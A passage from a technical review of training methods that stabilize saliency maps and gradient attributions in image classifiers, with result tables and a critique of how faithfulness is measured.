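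( max|a′| · ‖w‖ + ½ · max|a″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − u‖ ) · ‖x′ − x‖

The first term remains even if the unit is linear, because integrated gradients multiply by the feature's distance from the baseline and so change when the feature does. In the logistic example, the bound is 0.73 for an input at distance 1 from the baseline and 1.21 at distance 2. The bound therefore gives no general reason to expect integrated gradients to be more stable than plain gradients.

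### Deep networks and ReLU units

A single unit's map is always a multiple of w, so a change in the input can make it longer or shorter but cannot change which pixels stand out. In a larger network, the gradient combines the weights of many units, and the pattern changes as some units switch on and others off. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two ReLU units:

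g(x) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

At the input (0, −0.01), only the second unit is active and the gradient is (0.71, −0.71). At (0.005, 0), both are active and the gradient is (1.41, 0). The inputs are 0.011 apart and the output is 0.0071 for both, but x₂ has lost all its attribution.

The one-unit bound does not cover ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is 0 everywhere else, which wrongly suggests that the gradient is perfectly stable. Dombrowski and colleagues instead count the kinks, the points where the slope jumps. For two inputs joined by a path of constant output, they bound the squared change in the gradient by the number of kinks on the path times the product of all the layers' squared weight norms. Smaller weights therefore lower this bound too.

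A common smooth replacement for ReLU is Softplus, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β. Its slope never exceeds 1 and its second derivative never exceeds β/4, so a small β gives a gentle bend and a very large β gives almost a ReLU. For fully connected networks with L layers and smooth activations, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖H‖ ≤ c · Σₘ a^(L+m−2) · ( ∏ₗ≤ₘ ‖Wₗ‖² ) · ( ∏ₗ>ₘ ‖Wₗ‖ )

where m runs from 1 to L, a and c are now the largest first and second derivatives of the activation, and ‖Wₗ‖ is the norm of layer l's weights. With one layer, this is the bound of Bhusal and colleagues.

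The bound becomes very loose with more layers. Six layers with a norm of 10 each and β = 1 give a limit of about 3 × 10¹¹. In the six-layer convolutional networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained with β = 1 and no Hessian penalty, the Hessian norms were between 1 and 60. The theorem does not strictly apply to convolutional layers, but the comparison shows that the bound can be used to choose which quantities to reduce, but not to predict how stable a real network's maps are.

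### Penalizing the change in integrated gradients

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, put the change in the explanation into the loss directly. They minimize

ℓ(x) + λ · max over x′ near x of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

where ℓ is the prediction loss, and IG(x, x′) are integrated gradients of that loss with the training example x as the baseline. They divide the change in the loss between x and x′ among the features. If a path from some other baseline goes through x on its way to x′, the attributions at x′ are the attributions at x plus IG(x, x′). The penalty therefore measures how much the explanation changes along the last part of such a path.

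Adversarial training is a weaker version of this objective. If λ = 1 and the L1 norm of the attributions is replaced by their sum, completeness makes the sum equal to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). The objective is then the largest loss near x, which is what adversarial training minimizes. The difference matters when contributions cancel. If a change in one pixel raises the loss by 0.5 and a change in another lowers it by 0.4, the sum is 0.1 but the L1 norm is 0.9. Adversarial training hardly penalizes this case, although both pixels' attributions have changed considerably. Chen and colleagues proved that the two objectives are the same for one-layer networks with common losses, so training these networks for stable predictions also trains them for stable attributions.

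They also tried a combined version, which minimizes the largest value of ℓ(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁, where β is now a penalty weight. *FAR* (2020) generalized both to any attribution method and any measure of the difference between two maps.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained networks by slightly altering each correctly classified image to try to change its map while keeping the prediction the same. They compared the original and altered images' maps by measuring the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels (the top 100, or the top 1,000 for photographs of flowers) and the rank correlation over all pixels.

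| Data and training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Top pixels shared (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, natural | 90.9 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 0.461 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 85.7 | 73.0 | 46.1 | 0.625 |
| Fashion-MNIST, L1 norm | 85.1 | 66.0 | 59.2 | 0.617 |
| Fashion-MNIST, combined | 85.4 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 0.675 |
| Flowers, natural | 86.8 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0.498 |
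| Flowers, adversarial | 83.8 | 41.9 | 55.9 | 0.778 |
| Flowers, L1 norm | 85.3 | 24.3 | 64.7 | 0.759 |
| Flowers, combined | 82.4 | 47.1 | 66.3 | 0.797 |

The combined version beat adversarial training on both stability measures for these datasets, MNIST and a set of traffic signs. The L1 norm alone kept more of the top pixels than adversarial training did, but its rank correlation was lower on Fashion-MNIST and the flowers, so Chen and colleagues' claim of consistent improvement holds only for the combined version. Adversarial training gave more than half of the combined version's gain in top pixels kept on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST.

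The penalty was also hard to minimize. At the end of training on MNIST, the prediction loss was typically about 1, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues found that training became unstable as networks got deeper, and suspected that the second derivatives the method requires were the cause.

### Weight decay, smooth activations and a Hessian penalty

The bound for deep networks contains the weights and the activation's derivatives, and Dombrowski and colleagues tried to reduce both. They used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, to lower the weight norms, and softplus with a small β to lower the activation's second derivative. They also penalized the Hessian by adding ζ‖H‖² to the loss for each training example, where ‖H‖² is the sum of its squared entries.

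Softplus alone does not restrict which functions a network can compute. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that a network with β = 1 can exactly reproduce one with β = 10 if its first-layer weights are ten times as large and its last-layer weights a tenth as large, with the biases adjusted to match. Smoother activations help because networks trained from scratch do not make this adjustment, and their weight norms stay about the same whatever the value of β.

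Computing the whole Hessian H takes one backward pass per input value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated its norm from a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ‖Hv‖² over many such vectors is ‖H‖². For example, if H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then ‖Hv‖² = 4v₁² + v₂², which averages to 5. Each estimate takes two backward passes, one for the gradient and one for the derivative of the gradient's product with v. The method needs Softplus because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's scores are zero almost everywhere, which would leave the penalty nothing to reduce.

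The table shows results for one convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last column is the correlation between the gradient maps before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Weight decay | Activation | ζ | Accuracy (%) | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | 0 | 86.1 | 0.62 |
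| 0.01 | ReLU | 0 | 81.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | 86.8 | 0.63 |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 85.6 | 0.34 |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 85.7 | 0.73 |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 85.6 | 0.84 |

Moderate weight decay nearly doubled the correlation without lowering accuracy, and it adds almost no computation. The Hessian penalty raised the correlation further, also without lowering accuracy. Shrinking gradients cannot explain these gains, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the maps. They might explain the gains from the stability penalty that Plumb and colleagues used on images.

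Dombrowski and colleagues recommend combining all three methods, but the combination may help accuracy more than stability. With β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁶, the correlation was 0.73 with or without a weight decay of 0.0005, but no network without weight decay exceeded 86.5% accuracy. The full combination also made integrated gradients more stable, raising their correlation from 0.53 to 0.82.

A smaller Hessian can also reflect a smaller gradient, since halving a network's scores halves both. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore penalizes a normalized curvature, which does not change when the gradient is rescaled. The method limits this curvature layer by layer, which avoids computing Hessians and applies to all inputs instead of only the training examples. It uses a shifted form of Softplus that stays close to the origin. The paper reports more stable gradients with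 no loss of training accuracy.

### The largest curvature and the order of the features

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) treats stability as a limit on how much the map can change per unit change in the input. Its method, Smooth Surface Regularization, penalizes the largest curvature, while the Hessian penalty sums the squared curvatures in all directions. If the curvatures in three perpendicular directions are 4, 3 and 0, the largest is 4 and the Hessian norm is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

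Whether to reduce the largest curvature or ‖H‖ depends on the changes the map has to withstand. In this example, the worst step of length 0.1 changes the map by about 0.4, in proportion to the largest curvature. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in every feature gives an average squared change of σ²‖H‖², which depends on all the curvatures. Dombrowski and colleagues' noise test therefore measures almost exactly what their Hessian penalty reduces. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* reports that its method takes less computation than adversarial training or the L1 penalty of Chen and colleagues, and that it works for ReLU networks.

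Readers often look only at which features rank highest, and a map's values can change without changing that order. R2ET, the method in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), widens the gaps between attributions instead of trying to reduce curvature. If the attributions are (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), lowering the first by 0.03 puts the second feature on top, but the same change to (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) leaves the order as it was.

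The gaps between attributions and the curvature both affect how far the input can move before the order of the features changes. If a step of length r changes each attribution by at most kr, two features whose attributions differ by g cannot swap places until r exceeds g/(2k). Doubling the gap protects the order as much as halving k. However, if two pixels matter equally, the penalty stabilizes their order by pushing the network to rely more on one of them, even if there is no reason in the data to prefer either.

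### Learning rates and a comparison on ImageNette

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* argues that a large learning rate can replace these penalties. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½cθ² for a single parameter θ. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηc, so if ηc exceeds 2, each step lands further from the minimum than the last. A large η therefore prevents training from settling where the loss curves sharply in the parameters. The paper proves that the expected curvature with respect to the input falls as well, under assumptions that include a smooth loss and training that is close to convergence.

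The comparison used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained from scratch on ImageNette. Sensitivity is based on the largest distance between the rescaled maps of an image and an altered copy, with a deduction if the predictions differ. It is about 0 if the maps have the same pattern and about 2 if they are exact opposites.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy (%) | Transformer sensitivity |
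|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation during training | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation inserted afterwards | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |

The ResNet-50 with an activation inserted after training had perfectly stable maps but an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. A stability score therefore means little without the accuracy. The gradient penalty, essentially the one Ross and Doshi-Velez used, gave the best accuracy but took about four times as long as standard training. A large learning rate gave nearly the same results with almost no extra computation.

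These results come from small datasets and networks trained from scratch, and the sensitivity varied widely. For standard training it was 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.5. ReLU networks can have nonzero curvature in this comparison because the maps are gradients of the log-probability, which includes a softmax step that is nonlinear even when the scores fed into it are piecewise linear.

The gain often does not carry over to maps based on a transformer's attention weights. These weights sum to 1, and the more concentrated they are, the more they can change. For example, equal attention to four image patches gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), while attention concentrated on a single patch can jump from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). Larger learning rates made attention more concentrated and the attention maps more sensitive. Removing the normalization from the attention layers made large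 learning rates helpful again, but the effect depended strongly on the activation function, and the new layers could not reuse pretrained weights.

### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues started from their one-unit bound and asked whether adversarial training makes gradient maps more stable. Adversarial training was already known to make the maps sparser, because for small changes to the input it acts like an L1 penalty on the gradient, as Gong and colleagues derived. Its effect on curvature is less certain, because it limits changes in the loss, not in the gradient. It would hardly penalize the function x + 0.01 sin(100x), for example, because the output is almost the same as that of a straight line.

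To reduce such ripples, they added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block of the network. If A is the stack of feature maps at that point, the block computes

A + Conv( G(A) )

where G blurs each feature map with a 3 × 3 filter, and Conv is a learned 1 × 1 convolution that mixes the blurred maps. The block adds the result to the original maps, so fine detail can still reach later layers. The loss contains no new term. The smoothing is part of the architecture, and the rest of the training is the same as in ordinary adversarial training.

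Bhusal and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNette. They scored the maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noisy values interpolated from the surroundings and recorded how far performance fell. A larger fall gives a higher score. In cells with two values, the first is for plain gradients and the second for integrated gradients.

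| Data and training | Accuracy (%) | Gini | Relative output stability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, natural | 89.9 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 11.03 / 7.26 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 13.12 / 9.19 | 0.21 / 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 11.77 / 8.56 | 0.23 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 90.9 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 2.33 / 4.25 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
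| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 2.55 / 4.48 | 0.23 / 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 2.54 / 4.36 | 0.24 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette, natural | 96.3 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 2.74 / 5.56 | 0.13 / 0.33 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 2.88 / 5.60 | 0.13 / 0.40 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 2.77 / 5.57 | 0.19 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets. It also improved input-side stability under random noise, and smoothing improved it further, most clearly on ImageNette. But output-side stability got worse in all six comparisons. Smoothing recovered part of this drop but never restored stability to the level of natural training. For plain gradients, it recovered about 65% of the drop on Fashion-MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 79% on ImageNette.

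Faithfulness changed little on Fashion-MNIST and mostly rose on the other two datasets. Smoothing lowered it slightly for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with smoothing. Accuracy under attack rose from below 10% to 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 54.3% on CIFAR-10, but reached only 12.2% on ImageNette, or 13.5% with smoothing. The map scores cover only images that all three networks classified correctly, so they exclude the many ImageNette images that the adversarially trained networks got wrong.

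### Why the two stability measures disagree

Relative output stability is a ratio:

max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

Here φ is the map, z contains the network's output scores, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel, and a small minimum value keeps the ratio's denominator from reaching zero.

The ratio can rise even when the map becomes more stable. Suppose that, for a natural network, the relative change in the map is 0.20 and the change in the scores is 0.10, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these to 0.12 and 0.05, the map changes less than before but the ratio rises to 2.4. We should expect a smaller denominator, since adversarial training is designed to make outputs less sensitive.

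Sparse maps also do badly on this measure because it uses relative change and many of their attributions are close to zero. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that maps may fluctuate even when the output barely changes. This could be true, but steadier outputs and sparser maps could also explain the published ratios. Reporting the changes in the maps and in the scores separately would help decide between these explanations.

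### How much of the gain comes from smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues also moved the smoothing block deeper into the CIFAR-10 network. Output-side stability for plain gradients was worse than under natural training by 0.21 with the block in its usual place, 0.23 with it after the second residual block, and 0.24 with it after the third. Adversarial training without smoothing was worse by 0.22, so moving the block deeper gave no benefit.

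They then replaced the Gaussian filter with a mean or median filter. On ImageNette, both gave better output-side stability than natural training. The mean filter scored 2.52 for plain gradients and 5.03 for integrated gradients, compared with 2.74 and 5.56 for natural training. On Fashion-MNIST, the median filter gave the best score for plain gradients (10.01) and the worst for integrated gradients (11.94). For the Gaussian filter with integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the filter comparison lists a score of 4.16, but the main results list 4.36. The lower score would be better than natural training, and the higher one is worse.

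The difference between the Gaussian and mean filters is surprising, because the two should be almost identical if the code follows the published formula. In that formula, the width of the Gaussian depends on the size of the input image. For a Fashion-MNIST image, the standard deviation is 4.55 pixels, so the corner weights in a 3 × 3 window are only 5% lower than the central one. For ImageNette, the weights are practically equal.

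Even so, their scores for plain gradients on ImageNette differ by 0.25, while adversarial training changed the score by only 0.14. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, they differ by 1.62, nearly as much as the 1.93 by which adversarial training worsened the score. Differences of this size between nearly identical networks suggest that chance variation between training runs is large. Bhusal and colleagues report one value per setting, so telling how much of the recovery is due to smoothing would require several runs with different random seeds.

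## Whether better-looking maps are more faithful to the model

Property penalties and adversarial training make saliency maps smoother, sparser or more stable, but these improvements do not imply that the maps are more faithful to the model or that the networks are more reliable. The simplest counterexample comes from softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

### Identical predictions, different maps

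For class scores f₁ to f_C, softmax gives class i the probability exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Adding the same function g(x) of the input to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every score changes by ∇g(x). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that g can be any function, so the gradient of a single score may contain no information about how the network tells classes apart.

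Suppose two networks sort inputs with a single feature x into two classes. The first computes the scores (3x, 0) and the second computes (0, −3x). Both give the first class the probability 1/(1 + e⁻³ˣ), so their predictions are the same for every x. But the gradient of the first class's score is 3 in the first network and 0 in the second. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 give x attributions of again 3 and 0. Both attributions satisfy completeness, because each equals the change in that score between the baseline and the input.

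A network could use this freedom to satisfy a penalty on score gradients, as in the earlier example of the blank cat map. If it subtracts the largest score from all of them, the scores (5, 2, 1) become (0, −3, −4), and the predicted class always has a score of 0. Every map is then blank, except where two classes tie. A ReLU network can compute this subtraction, which doesn't change the prediction loss because that depends only on the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect on a pretrained VGG19. Maps computed from the scores were strongly distorted, but those computed from the probabilities did not change.

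Ordinary networks nevertheless have fairly structured score gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that each score acts as a rough model of what inputs of its class look like, with exp(fᵢ(x)) as an unnormalized probability density. A gradient map would then highlight the pixels that make an image more or less typical of its class, which need not be the pixels that separate that class from others. For example, if most photographs of both cats and dogs show grass, more grass could raise both scores without changing the probability of "cat".

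They tested this idea with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Starting from random images, they followed the gradient to increase a class score, then had a separate classifier label the results. The classifier recognized the intended class in 59% of the images from a network trained without a gradient penalty and 80% of those from a network trained with a penalty on the size of its gradients. The penalized network's maps also looked cleaner. Gradient penalties may therefore improve the look of maps partly because they make the scores a better model of each class's appearance.

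### What log-probabilities and score differences repair

The obvious response is to penalize a quantity that a shared shift cannot affect. In both networks in the example, the logarithm of the first class's probability p is −ln(1 + e⁻³ˣ), with gradient 3(1 − p), and the difference between the two scores is 3x, with gradient 3. Adversarial training and the penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez already act on the loss, so a shared shift doesn't help a network satisfy them.

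This reply works only if the maps are computed from the same quantity used in training. Bhusal and colleagues train on the loss but compute their maps from the score of the predicted class, so their training doesn't directly constrain the part of the gradient that all classes share.

Gradients of log-probabilities also become very small when the network is confident. In the example, the gradient is 1.5 at x = 0 but only 0.007 at x = 2, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random noise from training can dominate such small values. Score differences avoid this problem, but the map then depends on the comparison class, because the pixels that distinguish a dog from a wolf are not the ones that distinguish it from a lorry. Whichever of these quantities the maps use, two networks can make almost the same predictions and still have very different maps.

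### Judging a model by the property it was trained on

If researchers train a network with a total-variation penalty, low total variation in its maps shows only that the optimization worked. A network with blank maps would score even better, so a good score does not show that the explanations improved.

The circularity is harder to notice when the training signal and the test have different names. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, fine-tuned vision transformers using a search for the image regions that matter most. The search favours regions that give a high predicted probability on their own and lower the probability when removed. Training then makes the network follow the same search path on a flipped copy of the image.

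To measure faithfulness, they added the highest-ranked parts of an image to a blank one or deleted them from the original, much as Yoshikawa and Iwata did. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, insertion rose from 0.45 to 0.68 and deletion fell from 0.14 to 0.05. But the search uses nearly the same two quantities, so the network may simply have learned to do well on this kind of test.

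A different attribution method gives a more independent check. The share of images whose highest attribution fell on the object rose from 82% to 89% with the search method, but stayed at about 86% with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method. On the larger ViT-L/16, the Grad-ECLIP figure rose from 49% to 56%, so the improvement carried over to Grad-ECLIP on only one of the two networks.

Researchers can also avoid the circularity by planting the ground truth, which means building a dataset in which only certain features predict the label. Tseng and colleagues did this by inserting DNA motifs. A network that predicts well on such data must use at least some of the planted features. But if several of them carry the same information, the network may use only one, and a faithful map then won't highlight the others. If the data contain a known shortcut, researchers can also test the model itself,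 because a model that relies on the shortcut should lose accuracy when the shortcut stops predicting the label.

### Where removal tests mislead

Removal tests work on real data, but their result depends on which output they measure. In the two networks with identical predictions, changing x from 1 to 0 lowers the first class's score by 3 in one network and leaves it unchanged in the other, although the class's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.5 in both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

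Remove and Retrain (ROAR) addresses the earlier objection that images with missing pixels are unlike those the network was trained on. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new network on the result. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, deleting the pixels that a faithful method ranks highest should reduce the new network's accuracy much more than deleting random pixels does. Testing each fraction of deleted pixels requires another training run, so researchers have used ROAR only at small scale.

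*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) argues that ROAR, because it retrains the network, assesses which features matter in the data, not which ones matter to the original model. Suppose four neighbouring pixels always have the same value, and a network uses only one of them. A faithful map highlights only that pixel. After it is removed, a retrained network can use the other three, so accuracy stays the same. A blurred map highlights all four, and removing them lowers accuracy. ROAR therefore gives the blurred map a better score, even though it is less faithful.

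This example matches a bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found on three image datasets. Processing a map without access to the model or the data cannot add information about the model, but it often improved ROAR scores, and blurrier masks tended to score better. A smoothness penalty could therefore raise a ROAR score by making maps blurrier.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If maps for one class always highlight the left side of the image and maps for another the right, the retrained network can predict the label from the gap's position. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD, the removal test that Bhusal and colleagues used. ROAD needs no retraining, and its interpolated pixels make the gap harder to detect, but *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that the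 method works only for images. Song and colleagues also found the preference for blurry masks in ROAD, which is a reason for caution about Bhusal and colleagues' small faithfulness gains.

Comparing two networks adds another difficulty, because a network that tolerates damaged images will seem to rank unimportant pixels better. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value, and the network with the gradient penalty kept more of its accuracy than the natural one. To rule out a difference in robustness, they then used both networks' maps to choose which pixels to replace in the natural network's inputs. The penalized network's maps identified the natural network's unimportant pixels better than the natural network's own gradients did.

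They interpret this as evidence that the penalty makes gradients more explanatory, and recommend networks trained with it to anyone who has to use score gradients. But the better map came from a different network, so it cannot have done well by capturing what was specific to the natural network. It may have done well by identifying pixels that contain little information for any classifier.

### Better localization without a clear gain in faithfulness

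Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, applied several tests to the same networks. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients, with and without a penalty on unstable maps. If m(x) is the Grad-CAM map of image x, and T is a random crop or flip, the penalty is

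−log [ exp(s(T(m(x)), m(T(x)))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(T(m(x)), m(Tⱼ(xⱼ)))/τ) ]

where s is cosine similarity, τ is a constant and j runs over all images in the batch, including x. The penalty is low when transforming the image transforms its map in the same way, and when the map differs from those of other images. Training uses no tumour outlines. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five splits of the patients.

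| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.6 ± 1.9 | 94.9 ± 1.6 |
| Maps with their highest value in the tumour (%) | 27.2 ± 3.8 | 36.0 ± 4.0 |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour (%) | 11.2 ± 1.6 | 18.0 ± 2.7 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

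The maps moved towards the tumours, but faithfulness improved on one removal test, worsened on another and did not change on the third. These differences are no larger than the variation between splits, so the results show no clear gain in faithfulness, and the disagreement between tests may be due to chance. Akter and colleagues used one random seed and did not measure the maps' consistency, which the penalty targets.

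A map that covers the tumour better could even be less faithful, since a faithful map should highlight the surrounding anatomy if the network relies on it. Earlier work showed that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other parts of the image, using anatomy and the choice of slice. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94% with and without the penalty, yet fewer than 13% of the maps had their highest value inside the tumour.

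*TriGuard* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Penalizing the entropy of the attributions, which encourages concentrated maps, improved both insertion and deletion scores for a small convolutional network on MNIST. MNIST may suit this penalty unusually well, because its images are handwritten digits on a black background and few pixels carry any information.

### Gaussian smoothing after training

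*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) measures the drawback of smoothing more directly, although it studies SmoothGrad, a post-processing method, rather than training. Ye and Farnia varied σ, the standard deviation of the noise that SmoothGrad adds to an image. In their paper, stability means that networks trained on different data give similar maps, and fidelity means that the smoothed map stays close to the unsmoothed one.

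When maps are smoothed with noise of standard deviation σ, the proven upper bound on their instability shrinks as σ grows, but the bound on their loss of fidelity grows in proportion to σ. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed the same trade-off. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate halves of a million ImageNet images, noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range doubled the overlap between the 500 highest-ranked pixels, from 0.061 to 0.122. The networks still disagreed about most of these pixels after smoothing.

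High fidelity in this sense does not make a map faithful to the model, because the unsmoothed gradient can itself be misleading. At x = 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.16. Smoothing reduces fidelity here, but the smoothed gradient reflects some of x's effect on the output.

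Stability between networks isn't always desirable either, because faithful maps of two networks should differ if the networks rely on different features. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend less smoothing for finding the cause of a model's error, and more for learning about the data. Their trade-off does not apply directly to smoothness penalties, which change the network itself and so change its unsmoothed map too.

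### Better maps and better generalization

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected improved maps to indicate a more reliable model, but their X-ray results in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* contradicted this. Their methods use expert annotations, so they are not property penalties, but the experiments still tested whether a good map indicates a good model.

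The first experiment used artificial images in which one or two crosses determined the class. In the training images, a box in the bottom corner also indicated the class, but its position was reversed in the test images. A network trained in the usual way relied on the box and ranked every pair of test images from different classes in the wrong order, giving an AUC of 0. Methods that discouraged the use of pixels outside the crosses improved both the AUC and the overlap between the maps and the crosses, and the two rose together.

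In the X-ray experiments, networks were trained to detect an enlarged heart or pneumonia. In the training data, 90% of the images with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, and 90% of the images with pneumonia came from one of two camera views. The test images reversed these proportions. GradMask penalizes gradients outside the annotated region. ActDiff penalizes the distance between the network's internal features for an image and for a copy whose pixels outside that region are shuffled. "Masked" means ordinary training on the shuffled copies. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the annotation, divided by their combined area.

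| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Across all training runs with a shortcut, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between AUC and overlap on either X-ray dataset. For pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC but slightly lower overlap than natural training. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC was at chance level. For hearts, the method with the highest AUC had the lowest overlap.

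They suggest that shortcuts in real images may not be in a separate place from the relevant features. A different camera view changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a network can use the shortcut while its map highlights only the lungs. A saliency map shows which pixels the network uses, but not which aspect of them.

They caution that their samples were small and that their training and test data differed greatly. They suggest that methods without annotations might show a closer relationship. Gao and colleagues note that most studies of training on explanations evaluate explanation quality separately from task performance, so the relationship between the two remains largely unexplored.

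### Transformers and language models

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks. Bhusal and colleagues note that they did not test transformers or vision–language models, and several transformer studies measured accuracy or stability but not faithfulness. Jiao and colleagues did measure faithfulness when they fine-tuned vision transformers with two earlier consistency penalties, including the one from the brain-scan experiment. The table shows their results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Stability is the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after flipping the image.

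| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, baseline | 93.6 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B, consistency | 91.9 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B, contrastive consistency | 92.6 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| ViT-L, baseline | 92.2 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| ViT-L, consistency | 89.8 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| ViT-L, contrastive consistency | 90.1 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

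Neither penalty made the maps more stable. Insertion got worse in all four comparisons, and deletion improved in three of them. The penalties acted on Grad-ECLIP maps, while the examples of the stability test use the search method. If the published scores also use it, consistency in Grad-ECLIP maps did not carry over to the search method's maps.

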